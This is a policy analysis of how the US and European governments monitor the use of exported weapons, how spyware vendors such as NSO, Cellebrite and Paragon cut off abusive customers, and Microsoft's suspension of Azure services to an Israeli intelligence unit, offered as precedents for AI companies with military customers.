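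GAO recommended that the Pentagon evaluate whether Golden Sentry, its program for monitoring weapons transferred to foreign forces, gives reasonable assurance about how recipients use them. The Pentagon agreed in 2022, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

The distinction matters even more for software. An army's possession of an AI model is seldom in doubt, and copies are not kept in a storeroom that can be inspected, so monitors would learn almost nothing by checking only possession.

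### Inventories in Ukraine and Israel

Even checking that armed forces still have the weapons is difficult during a war. The Pentagon Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) covered $1.699 billion worth of sensitive weapons in Ukraine that required enhanced monitoring. It found that inventories were overdue for 59% of them by value in June 2023. The Pentagon had too few staff at the supply hubs, and those staff could not travel freely in Ukraine. An overdue inventory does not mean that a weapon is missing, and the evaluation did not examine whether anyone had diverted weapons.

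The share of items with up-to-date inventories then rose from 40% to 88% between June 2023 and May 2024, according to DoD OIG's *Follow-Up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024). The number of items grew by 81% over the same period, but the number without an up-to-date inventory still fell by nearly two-thirds, from 60 to about 22 for every 100 items there were in June 2023.

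Much of the gain came from Ukraine's own quarterly reports on its weapons. DSCA lets recipients report on their own weapons where its staff cannot safely go. Ukraine had a strong incentive to reassure its main supplier, which probably made it keep better records but also gave it a reason to hide losses. Staff also recorded more serial numbers before shipment, so they at least knew what Ukraine should have.

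Before the war in Gaza, the Pentagon had records for 69% of the items in Israel that required enhanced monitoring. That share had fallen to 44% by November 2024, according to an inspector general's audit reported by Noury (2025). Officials could not track 42 deliveries of more than four million munitions between October 2023 and April 2024, because Israel had already sent much of the equipment into action. The auditors blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions. Ukraine's record suggests that inventories don't have to get worse during a war, at least when the recipient cooperates and the Pentagon changes its methods.

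The audit's stated concern was that adversaries might obtain American technology. Even a complete inventory of the weapons would not have shown what Israel's forces hit with them.

### Yemen

The war in Yemen is the clearest case of officials failing to examine how weapons were used. A coalition led by Saudi Arabia, with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as its other main member, carried out about 23,000 airstrikes between March 2015 and August 2021. The United Nations estimates that they killed or injured more than 18,000 civilians. In 2018 the coalition took responsibility for an attack that killed more than 40 children.

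The Pentagon administered at least $54.6 billion in military support to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in fiscal years 2015 to 2021, according to GAO's *Yemen* (2022). Some of this paid for air defences and training, so the sum does not measure the value of the weapons the coalition used in Yemen. GAO found no evidence that the Pentagon or the State Department had investigated any incident of possible unauthorised use. WTOP (2022) reported that officials at Central Command, which oversees US forces in the region, did not know how embassy staff could find out what the weapons had hit. The State Department replied to GAO that it had documented its oversight of attacks on civilians, but GAO read the documents and did not change its conclusion.

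Some support also fell outside the monitoring law, because the law's monitoring duty does not apply to the separate logistics agreements under which the Pentagon can exchange supplies with partner forces. These agreements can cover general-purpose bombs and in-flight refuelling.

The United States stopped refuelling coalition aircraft and paused some weapons sales at various times, partly because of the civilian deaths. These were political decisions that didn't require proof that a particular American bomb had killed particular people. They were therefore quicker than a formal investigation, but easier for a later administration to reverse.

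In August 2023 the State Department adopted a procedure for handling reports that a foreign force had harmed civilians with American weapons. Officials first establish what happened and whether an American weapon was involved, then assess what the incident means for policy and choose a response. This was the first procedure GAO accepted as meeting its recommendation to the State Department on Yemen.

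The Pentagon has not completed its part of the work. In February 2026 its officials told GAO that they were still reviewing their guidance on civilian harm. A former official told The Intercept (2026) that the Pentagon's centre for reducing such harm had lacked any budget or authority since March 2025. He is not neutral, because he lost his job after objecting to the cuts. However, an inspector general's evaluation also warned that the Pentagon might not be complying with its policy.

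### What follows a reported violation

Under the law, a country that substantially violates its agreement can lose the right to further American weapons until the president certifies that the violation has stopped. The State Department must also tell Congress promptly when it learns that a substantial violation may have occurred.

In practice, violations seldom have these consequences. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) examined a Pentagon tracker with 158 possible violations, most from 2019 to 2024. Of the 53 cases still open in February 2025, 23 were more than three years old. For 76 of the 158, the tracker recorded neither the status nor the findings of the State Department's investigation. The department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. Officials told GAO that they usually waited to confirm a violation before considering a report, although the law does not require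 confirmation for substantial violations.

Some of the neglected cases were serious. An adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile, and the official responsible said he had not investigated, even though the tracker listed its serial number. Another official could not remember an allegation that a US military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation.

GAO also examined 12 incidents in 12 countries more closely. While these were under investigation, US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the same countries. GAO did not choose the incidents to be representative, and some may have been minor. But the department could document its findings or actions for only two of them, so officials approving a sale often had no way to learn how serious the earlier incident was.

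In one of those two cases, the Pentagon suspected that a country was using an aircraft for an unauthorised purpose. The State Department decided there was no violation, because the sale agreement had not clearly limited how the country could use the aircraft. Vague terms can thus make monitoring ineffective even when officials notice and investigate suspected misuse.

In a separate case, the department found an unauthorised transfer and penalised the country by pausing its security aid and moving millions of dollars elsewhere.

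GAO's review covered only transfers between governments. A campaigner told The Intercept (2025) that most American arms exports are commercial sales, which the tracker leaves out.

### The Leahy laws

The Leahy laws are two statutes named after former senator Patrick Leahy. They bar the State Department and the Pentagon from aiding a unit of a foreign security force if there is credible information that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights, such as torture, rape or an unlawful killing. Aid can resume if the foreign government takes adequate steps to deal with those responsible.

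Officials applying these laws do not have to show that the unit used an American weapon, which is the hardest part of proving that a unit used weapons for an unauthorized purpose. A battalion that tortures prisoners can lose its aid even if it never uses its American rifles.

The laws have a large gap, however, because they cover aid but not weapons that a country buys with its own money. Saudi Arabia and the UAE paid for their government-to-government purchases themselves, so the Leahy laws would not have stopped those sales whatever their air forces did in Yemen. It is also hard to keep weapons from one unit when a government receives them in bulk and distributes them itself, and vetting depends on someone having reported the abuse.

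### Written assurances

Recipients of American weapons have long signed promises about use, transfer and security before delivery. In February 2024 President Biden went further with National Security Memorandum 20, which required countries receiving US-funded weapons to give "credible and reliable" written assurances that they would obey international humanitarian law, the law that protects civilians in war, and would not arbitrarily block American humanitarian aid. The US would pause transfers to any country that failed to give these assurances in time. The State Department also had to report to Congress on whether recipients were honoring them.

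The first report, in May 2024, covered seven countries at war, including Israel and Ukraine. It found it "reasonable to assess" that Israel had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with humanitarian law or with good practice for protecting civilians. But it said the government lacked complete information about which weapons Israel had used in particular attacks. It accepted Israel's assurances as credible, so deliveries under the memorandum could continue.

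The two conclusions are compatible only if a country's assurances can be credible overall even when it breaks them in some attacks. This might be reasonable if its army investigates violations and punishes those responsible. The memorandum set no threshold for how many violations, or how severe, would make an assurance no longer credible, so officials could acknowledge probable violations without automatically affecting the supply of weapons.

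The Trump administration rescinded the memorandum in February 2025. The older laws on monitoring and aid remained in force, but the duty to collect these assurances and report on them ended. The memorandum lasted only a year, too short to show whether it changed any army's conduct. It did make the State Department publicly assess how recipients had used American weapons, which Golden Sentry's inventories could not provide.

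### Swiss and German inspections

Switzerland and Germany also inspect weapons after shipment, on a much smaller scale. Switzerland began in 2012, after Swiss-made hand grenades turned up in Syria's civil war. An inquiry found that the UAE, the original buyer, had given some of them to Jordan years earlier. Switzerland now requires some buyers to accept inspections as a condition of sale, and its officials have made dozens of visits.

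One visit led to an unusually clear penalty. In 2018, Swiss inspectors in Lebanon looked for 40 guns that Switzerland had allowed a company to sell to the presidential guard two years earlier. They could find only nine. Switzerland then stopped approving arms exports to Lebanon.

Germany introduced inspections of exported weapons as a pilot scheme in 2015 and made its first visit, to India, in 2017. It made only a few early visits, mostly to count small arms, and the government reported that the weapons were where they should be. Because the visits were so few and were made with the host's agreement, they cannot establish that diversion is rare among Germany's customers.

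Switzerland and the United States check whether buyers still have the weapons, so neither would discover that a buyer had used its rifles on demonstrators. The Swiss response in Lebanon was firmer than most of the American responses GAO examined, but Switzerland gave up only a small market, whereas the United States would risk a military alliance by cutting off a major customer. A Pentagon official told GAO that embassy staff might not report even a small problem, such as badly secured night-vision devices, for fear of disrupting relations with the host country.

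### Could few violations mean success?

Defenders of the American system can argue that it prevents misuse in ways that leave no record. An army that depends on American spare parts has good reason not to misuse American weapons, and officials may refuse a dangerous buyer before any sale.

The argument is fairly convincing on whether recipients keep possession of their weapons. An army that knows inspectors will count its missiles every year has a reason not to sell one. Recipients themselves reported a problem, such as a lost item, in 15 of the 158 incidents in the Pentagon's tracker, which suggests that some of them take the rules seriously.

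The argument that monitoring deters abuse is much weaker when applied to how armies use weapons. Monitoring deters an army only if it expects to be caught and punished, and an army that read GAO's reports would have little reason to expect either. In Yemen, there were clearly incidents to investigate, despite the lack of investigations. Many of the 18,000 civilian casualties may have come from lawful attacks or from weapons made outside the United States, but nobody could know how many without investigating.

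Researchers could test the argument by comparing two independent lists of unlawful attacks. Suppose that investigators from a human rights group identify 40 unlawful strikes with American bombs from fragments at the sites. Officials separately record 10, and 5 strikes are on both lists. The officials therefore found 5 of the group's 40, or 12.5%. If they found the same share of all such strikes, the true total would be:

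10 ÷ 0.125 = 80 strikes.

Suppose that officials again record 10 strikes a few years later, but now find half of the strikes on the group's list. The estimated total of unlawful strikes would fall by three-quarters, from 80 to 20, while the official count stayed the same. If officials still found only 12.5% of the listed strikes, the estimate would remain 80, with no sign of deterrence.

The method works only if the lists are independent. The State Department or DSCA learned of 12 incidents in the tracker from news or social media, so researchers would have to remove such cases. Otherwise the overlap would make officials look better at finding violations than they are, and the estimated total would be too low.

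A second test could compare how the same army uses American weapons and weapons from other suppliers. If a new American condition deterred misuse, unlawful strikes with American bombs should fall relative to those with bombs from suppliers that imposed no such condition. The total number of unlawful strikes should also fall, because otherwise the army might just have switched bombs.

Both tests need information that governments rarely publish, such as which weapon an air force used in each strike. The State Department could more easily start by publishing how many attacks it examined and how many sales it refused because of a buyer's conduct, alongside the number of violations it confirmed.

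## Surveillance software: vendors that promise to cut off abusive governments

Several companies that sell phone-hacking tools to police and intelligence agencies have written their own human rights policies and promise to cut off customers that abuse the tools. These companies are the closest precedent for AI companies with military customers. NSO Group, Cellebrite and Paragon have cut off customers, mostly after outsiders exposed the abuse. There is little evidence that those customers then stopped spying on journalists and activists.

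### How NSO chooses its customers

NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010, makes Pegasus, spyware that copies messages and other data from a target's phone. Each sale must pass NSO's own review and then get an export licence from Israel's defence ministry, which NSO says has refused some of its applications.

NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) describes how the company reviews potential sales. Compliance staff score the buyer's country from 1 to 100, based on published ratings of press freedom, corruption, the rule of law and similar matters. In 2021 NSO raised the minimum score for a sale from 20 to 25. It also lists 58 countries it will not do business with. Riskier sales require more research, such as a local legal opinion, and may come with limits on the number of targets or with on-site audits. Customers promise in the contract to use Pegasus only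 against terrorism and serious crime, and not to target anyone for their political opinions.

Vendors can learn little from a country's score about the agency that will use the spyware. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021) reassured readers that most customers were in the European Union or the OECD. Poland is in both, and its Central Anti-Corruption Bureau requested the surveillance of Krzysztof Brejza, who was running an election campaign against the ruling party. Brejza told Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, that the authorities took 85,000 messages and that national television broadcast doctored versions. NSO says Pegasus cannot alter data on a phone, but a customer can still edit the copies.

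NSO has published some figures on how it applies its policy:

| | 2021 report | 2023 report |
|---|---|---|
| Sales refused over human rights | More than $300 million in total; about 15% of new Pegasus opportunities in the latest year | More than $80 million a year, about 35% of the value submitted for review |
| Reports of misuse | 12 in 2020 | 39 since January 2021 |
| Full investigations | 5 | 19 |
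| Customers cut off | 1 | 6 suspended or terminated, at a cost of $57 million in revenue |

These are the most detailed figures available on a surveillance vendor's refusals, but nobody independent has confirmed them. They also give little support for NSO's 2023 claim that its compliance programme had led to a "significant reduction" in reports of misuse. The 39 reports in three years average 13 a year, slightly more than the 12 in 2020. Reports may have fallen in 2022 and 2023 if most of the 39 came in 2021, when newspapers around the world were covering Pegasus, but that could be because fewer victims were finding out.

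In 2021 NSO also said that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5% of the times customers had used Pegasus. The true rate of misuse could be much higher, because people who don't know they were targeted can't complain. Suppose customers use Pegasus 10,000 times, and 1,000 of those uses target journalists or activists. If 40 of those targets find out and complain, allegations amount to 0.4% of uses, while the rate of misuse is 10%.

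In its latest report, from January 2026, NSO no longer discloses how many customers it rejected, investigated, suspended or terminated, according to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026).

### How outsiders find spyware

Outside whistleblowers, the press or campaign groups alerted NSO to 11 of the 12 cases of possible misuse it reviewed in 2020. In 2023 NSO said the vast majority of recent allegations had also come from outside the company.

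The most important outside investigators are Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and Amnesty International's Security Lab. Citizen Lab's *Paragon's Spyware* (2025) describes one investigation. After a tip from a colleague, researchers mapped the servers they believed Paragon and its customers were using. They disclosed their findings, targets received warnings, and analysts then examined the targets' phones for traces of the spyware.

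This method can prove that somebody hacked a particular phone, which is much stronger evidence than a customer's promise. But it only works if the target receives a warning or becomes suspicious and then gives the phone to an expert, so the number of confirmed cases is a minimum. It also may not identify the government responsible.

The Pegasus Project, a 2021 journalistic investigation coordinated by the non-profit Forbidden Stories, revealed that dozens of European activists, politicians and journalists were targeted with Pegasus spyware. It led to a European Parliament inquiry. According to *EU urged to act after Pegasus hit its spyware inquiry* (Popa, 2026), a member of the inquiry committee was hacked with Pegasus during the inquiry.

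### What happened to NSO

The US government put NSO on its Entity List in 2021, which barred it from trading with American companies without official approval. Grey Dynamics' *Paragon Spyware* says this left a gap in the market. Paragon later won US government contracts while presenting itself as a virtuous alternative, according to Associated Press' *US-backed Israeli company's spyware used to target European journalists, Citizen Lab finds*.

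WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, sued NSO in 2019 for using its network to attack about 1,400 users. A jury awarded $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025, Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut this to $4 million as excessive but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). The reduced award, which went to WhatsApp rather than the targeted users, is less than $3,000 per user and far below the $57 million that NSO says it lost by cutting off six customers.

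The order has proved hard to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp said that NSO was still attacking its users and asked Hamilton to hold the company in contempt. A Meta engineer testified to finding 23 new accounts that resembled earlier NSO tests. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how it had found them, because spyware makers could use that information to avoid detection. In October Hamilton ruled that WhatsApp had not provided "clear and convincing evidence" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing security information.

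Victims have had less success in court than WhatsApp. On 30 September 2026 a US court dismissed a suit against NSO Group by journalists at El Faro, a Central American news organisation, who plan to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. In Europe, Rijtano found only one criminal conviction of spyware sellers. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, whose Predator spyware was used against the journalist Thanasis Koukakis. The court suspended their sentences pending appeal, and nobody has identified who ordered the surveillance.

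### Cellebrite in Serbia

Cellebrite, another Israeli company, makes tools that unlock a phone and copy its contents. Unlike Pegasus, they work only if the police physically have the phone.

In December 2024, Amnesty International reported that Serbian police had used Cellebrite's tools to unlock the phones of a journalist and an activist, and had then installed NoviSpy, spyware that Cellebrite did not make (Paganini, 2025, *Cellebrite blocked Serbia from using its solution*). Serbia's security agency, the BIA, rejected the claims and said it obeyed the law (International IDEA, 2024).

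Cellebrite began an internal investigation. On 25 February 2025, two to three months after Amnesty's report, it announced that it had found it "appropriate to stop the use of our products by the relevant customers", in a statement quoted in Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025). This was quick compared with the three years the British contact point spent on the Gamma complaint. But Cellebrite did not name the customers, and its use of the words "at this time" left open the possibility of resuming supply.

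The abuse continued while Cellebrite was investigating. On 25 December, the Serbian authorities detained a student activist who had tried to attend a ruling-party rally, and Amnesty later found that they had used Cellebrite's tool on the student's phone (SHARE Foundation, *Cellebrite halts use of its forensic tool in Serbia*, 2025). Amnesty also found evidence of at least two further cases, according to a text republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Cellebrite could have suspended the accounts as soon as Amnesty published its evidence and restored them if the evidence proved wrong. This might have protected the student, though it would have interrupted honest police work for a few weeks.

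The halt did not end the surveillance of Serbian journalists. According to TechNadu's *Spyware Vendor’s Pall Mall Claims Trigger Civil Society Backlash*, Amnesty confirmed that someone had targeted them with Pegasus as recently as February 2025, the month Cellebrite acted. In October 2026, Bastión's *El spyware israelí no desaparece* reported that Citizen Lab had found Pegasus still active in the country, targeting pro-democracy figures. Losing Cellebrite might still matter to the police, because Pegasus is a different kind of tool and NSO limits how many phones a customer can infect.

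### Paragon in Italy

Paragon, founded in Israel in 2019 and now American-owned, sells spyware called Graphite that reads messaging apps. In January 2025 WhatsApp said Graphite had targeted about 90 people, including journalists and activists, in some two dozen countries. Italian targets included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini of the migrant rescue group Mediterranea Saving Humans.

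Less than a week later, Paragon ended its relationship with Italy, according to a Guardian report relayed by ANSA (2025). The Guardian's source was an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Days afterwards, the Italian government said nobody had withdrawn any contract. It then told parliament that everything it had not already disclosed about the case was classified (ANSA, *Govt 'has already provided all Paragon declassified info'*, 2025).

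In June 2025, Copasir, the Italian parliament's intelligence oversight committee, found that Italy's domestic and foreign intelligence agencies had each held a contract with Paragon, and that Italy had paused and then ended the contracts. Paragon replied that it had offered the government and parliament a way to check whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and had terminated the contracts because the authorities declined. Italian officials described the termination as mutual. They said that letting Paragon see the logs would have exposed sensitive data, according to TechNadu's *Spyware Maker Paragon Cuts Ties with Italian Government Amid Graphite Scandal*.

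It is impossible to tell whether Paragon or Italy ended the contracts without seeing their correspondence. Both had reputations to protect, and each may have taken steps to leave. But they agree that Paragon offered to check the logs and that Italy refused, so the company never checked them.

Copasir found that the agencies had lawfully targeted Casarini and two other activists, Beppe Caccia and David Yambio, but found no evidence that they had targeted Cancellato. The activists dispute the justification. Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists’ phones were infiltrated with spyware* reports that the contracts did not allow the agencies to target journalists or "human rights activists", and that Copasir found no breach of these terms. Copasir's findings are consistent only if the agencies had a reason other than activism for watching the three men. A ban on targeting activists therefore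 offers little protection if the customer decides why it is targeting someone.

Later evidence casts doubt on the finding about Cancellato. According to a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Italian prosecutors confirmed that hackers attacked three phones belonging to activists and a journalist at the same time in late 2024, which suggests a single campaign. If Italy's agencies attacked the activists' phones, they are obvious suspects in the attack on the journalist. But another government with access to Graphite could have carried it out, and the Italian government denies any involvement.

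Paragon's willingness to help had limits. Violante (2026) reports in *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* that by June 2026, more than a year into their investigation, Italian magistrates had received no answer from the company to requests they sent through Israel. Losing Italy does not seem to have hurt Paragon's business much. Smalley (2026) reports in *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* that Paragon and the defence firm its owner merged it with had $267 million in combined revenue in the year to June 2026, up 29%, and planned a stock market listing.

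### What the vendors can see and switch off

Gamma told the British contact point that no customer would buy a system the seller could shut down. NSO has since built a shutdown switch into Pegasus, and governments still buy it.

| Vendor | What it can see | How it can cut off a customer |
|---|---|---|
| NSO | A log of each operator's activity and targets, with the customer's permission | A remote "kill switch" that disconnects the whole system |
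| Cellebrite | Enough to investigate in Serbia, though how much is unclear | Ending the contract and stopping use, but old equipment may keep working |
| Paragon | No direct view of misuse; the customer has the logs | Withholding updates, after which the system fails within about 12 hours |

NSO's log would be valuable evidence because customers cannot alter or delete it, but they can refuse to open it. NSO appears to have softened its response to such refusals. In 2021 it said that refusing to cooperate "shall lead to immediate suspension", but by 2023 it said that a refusal "can result" in suspension.

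NSO has also said that it has "no visibility" into how customers use Pegasus. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Poland questions Israeli spyware security, expands cooperation with Turkey*, Polish investigators found that NSO retained technical access to the system in Poland, but they could not tell whether it had looked at intercepted data. NSO may well choose not to look, which would protect customers' lawful investigations but also keep the company from learning about abuses it would have to act on.

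One of NSO's safeguards works without anyone at the company reading a target's data. Its Pegasus spyware checks each target against a list of blocked devices and removes itself if it finds a match. NSO could use this to protect journalists, but the journalists would first have to trust NSO with their phone details.

The details about Paragon come from Sandvik (2026), *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London*, which partly relays a WIRED article. According to the article, Paragon could neither detect misuse nor disable a customer's system. If the system does stop working within 12 hours without updates, Paragon's inability to disable it matters little, because withholding updates would have nearly the same effect.

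Cellebrite seems to have less control over equipment it has already delivered. Sandvik also cites Citizen Lab's finding that Russia used a Cellebrite tool on an activist's phone after the company cancelled the contract. An old tool becomes less useful as phone makers fix security flaws, but it may still open older phones.

### The duty on European exporters

The EU makes exporters partly responsible for preventing abuse. Regulation 2021/821 on dual-use goods requires a licence to export surveillance products on its control list. Article 5 extends the requirement to unlisted products that buyers may intend to use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law.

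According to SIPRI, the article applies when a national authority tells an exporter that it needs a licence, or when an exporter's own due diligence shows that the buyer intends such a use. In the second case, the exporter must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. The article covers products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through information and telecommunication systems. Ordinary cameras and microphones usually fall outside it, according to WorldECR.

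For example, a European company might sell location-tracking software that is not on the control list. If it learned that a foreign police force wanted to use the software to find the organisers of a banned demonstration, it would have to report this before exporting. The rule therefore covers end use, which the EU's supply chain directive mostly leaves out.

The main weakness is that an exporter's duty to report depends on what it has found out, so a company that asks few questions will have little to report. US export law deals with this by treating wilful avoidance of the facts as knowledge. The European Commission's guidelines of October 2024 set out what exporters should examine, but the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed notes that they are not legally binding.

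Little is known about how often exporters have reported a sale under Article 5, or how often a report stopped a sale. The rule would not have prevented the Polish or Italian cases, because it covers exports from the EU and the customers in both cases were inside it. The European Parliament's inquiry proposed further protections in June 2023, including a fund for victims' legal costs and a laboratory to examine their phones. Three years later, a member of the inquiry committee told Rijtano that neither the Commission nor the member states had acted on these proposals.

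### Does secrecy hide the successes?

NSO argues that outsiders cannot judge its policy fairly because its customers require confidentiality. It says it cannot tell victims what an investigation found, or even confirm that a particular government is a customer. The public hears about hacked journalists but not about ministries that tried and failed to buy Pegasus, and it seldom hears about lawful uses. One unnamed Western European client told NSO that Pegasus had helped it free hostages.

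This is partly true. NSO probably turns away more buyers than its 15% figure includes, because its sales staff drop some before the formal review and countries on its exclusion list never get that far. The $57 million in lost revenue, if accurate, is also a real cost.

But confidentiality does not explain why NSO stopped publishing totals, which it had released twice without naming anyone. Amnesty International (2021) argued in a letter that NSO could publish details of its vetting process and, if it was serious about transparency, had to publish its audit results. Paragon went further and named Italy, becoming the first spyware company to publicly identify a customer after misuse, according to *Can an ‘ethical’ spyware maker justify providing its tech to ICE?* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025). Its revenue has since grown, so the admission evidently did not drive away many customers.

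Secrecy also hides abuse. Because NSO relies on outsiders to discover nearly all misuse, and most targets never have their phones examined, undetected abuses could far outnumber refused sales. A refusal protects people only if the buyer cannot get a similar tool elsewhere. Serbian authorities had access to NoviSpy as well as Cellebrite's products.

An independent auditor could test the vendors' claims without revealing any names. The auditor would draw a random sample of entries from customers' logs, check whether each target was a legitimate suspect and whether a judge had approved the surveillance, and publish only the share of entries that failed. NSO's logs are already suitable for this, and the company could make access to them a condition of every sale. Governments would probably resist, as Italy did when Paragon asked to check a single case.

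## Microsoft, Google and Amazon as suppliers to the Israeli military

In September 2025 Microsoft became the first US technology company known to have withdrawn services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began. Seven weeks earlier, journalists had reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. By the time Microsoft acted, the unit had apparently moved the recordings elsewhere, and there is no public evidence that the surveillance stopped. Google and Amazon supply the Israeli government under a contract that reportedly bars them from withdrawing services as Microsoft did.

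### The first review

Israel's defence ministry rents storage and AI services on Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud. According to Fortune, the Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products* reports that the army was also using Azure to transcribe and translate phone calls and text messages collected through mass surveillance, and checking the results against its own AI systems for choosing air strike targets. Internal Microsoft data linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit.

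After employees raised concerns, Microsoft reviewed its work for Israel's Ministry of Defense and hired an outside firm to help. Microsoft (2025) said on 15 May that the review, which included interviews with dozens of employees and a study of documents, had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI services to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft did not name the outside firm or publish its report.

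Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on government clouds supplied by other companies. Neither gap explains what the review missed, because the phone calls were reportedly on Microsoft's own cloud. Microsoft also does not open its customers' files in this kind of investigation, a more important limit that the May statement did not mention.

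### The recordings

The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation on 6 August 2025. It drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to record the whole population, which required far more space. Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and engineers from both organisations then built a separate area within Azure for the unit. Israeli sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour".

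By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The leaked documents do not show how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. JTA, citing The Guardian, put the unit's collection of calls at up to 8,000 terabytes.

Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the collection to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. The collection also served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank, and one officer said it gave the army an excuse when it wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason. Several sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks.

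Microsoft replied that it had not known about any surveillance of civilians, that its work with the unit was about cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. The army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found in its records a few weeks later.

### What Microsoft switched off

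On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, supervised by the law firm Covington & Burling. The company said its standard terms prohibited customers from storing phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

On 25 September, while the review was still under way, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit within the defence ministry, including particular cloud storage and AI services. The reviewers had examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening any of the ministry's content. They found evidence about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services that supported "elements of The Guardian's reporting".

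Billing records can show how much data a customer stores, where it stores the data and which AI tools it runs, but not what is in the files, although an employee's email might reveal that. Microsoft therefore confirmed parts of the story without establishing for itself what the recordings contained.

Microsoft's published statements do not say that Unit 8200 broke the ban on mass surveillance. But *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft privately told Israeli officials the unit had violated its terms of service. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, calls the block a suspension and says that Israel's defense ministry had a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. Microsoft thus acted on strong indications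 of a violation and left it to the customer to disprove them. By contrast, when the customer is a buyer of weapons, US officials usually wait to confirm a violation before they consider reporting it to Congress.

The suspension was narrow. Microsoft continued to provide the ministry with software, professional services, Azure storage and computing, and AI services including translation. It also kept helping to defend Israel's computer networks. Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the army from moving the surveillance to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. An Israeli security official, speaking anonymously, told the agency that the decision would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army. The official had reason to play down the loss, but Microsoft has published nothing that contradicts the claim.

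### Where the recordings went

Unit 8200 seems to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, more than a month before Microsoft disabled anything. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this account than for others.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands, and AI services | Microsoft, from its own records |
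| The customer transferred its data in August and then stored it with another provider | Microsoft, in a public statement |
| The data included millions of Palestinians' phone calls | Unnamed intelligence sources and leaked documents |
| The transfer began on 7 August, and Microsoft helped | Whistleblowers' screenshots, in a legal complaint |
| The unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud | Unnamed intelligence sources |

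Neither Amazon nor the army answered The Guardian's questions about where the data went. Microsoft has not named the new provider, and its 2026 summary mentions only press reports that the ministry planned to use "a competing cloud platform". It is therefore well established that the data moved, but not that Amazon received it.

The newspaper report probably prompted the customer to move its data, since the customer chose to do so before Microsoft had decided anything. In RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against Microsoft over Israeli data*, a Microsoft spokesperson says the investigation led to the September decision "and ultimately to the customer storing their data with another provider". But in the same statement, the company says the customer chose to transfer the data in August.

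The Irish Council for Civil Liberties makes a more serious charge, that Microsoft helped the ministry move evidence out of Europe and only then opened its investigation. In December 2025 the council sent Ireland's data protection regulator internal screenshots that appear to show Microsoft raising the ministry's storage quotas, which limit how much data a customer can move at once. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing of ‘illegal’* (2025) reports the council's argument that the ministry could not otherwise have moved so much data so quickly. Microsoft replied that customers own their data and that the transfer "in no way impeded our investigation".

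The reply is plausible for Microsoft's own review, which would not have opened the files anyway. It doesn't address the complaint about regulators, who might have been able to demand the data while it was in the Netherlands. If the screenshots are genuine, Microsoft could at least have left the quotas unchanged until it had decided whether to investigate.

Moving the recordings from one company's servers to another's would change very little for the people recorded. The unit lost the use of certain Microsoft AI tools and may have lost some time. A refusal by every large cloud company would have been a greater obstacle, because the unit's own servers had held only suspects' calls. But one source told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have cost the unit much less than using Microsoft's, so a general refusal might have delayed the project without preventing it.

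### Why the first review found nothing

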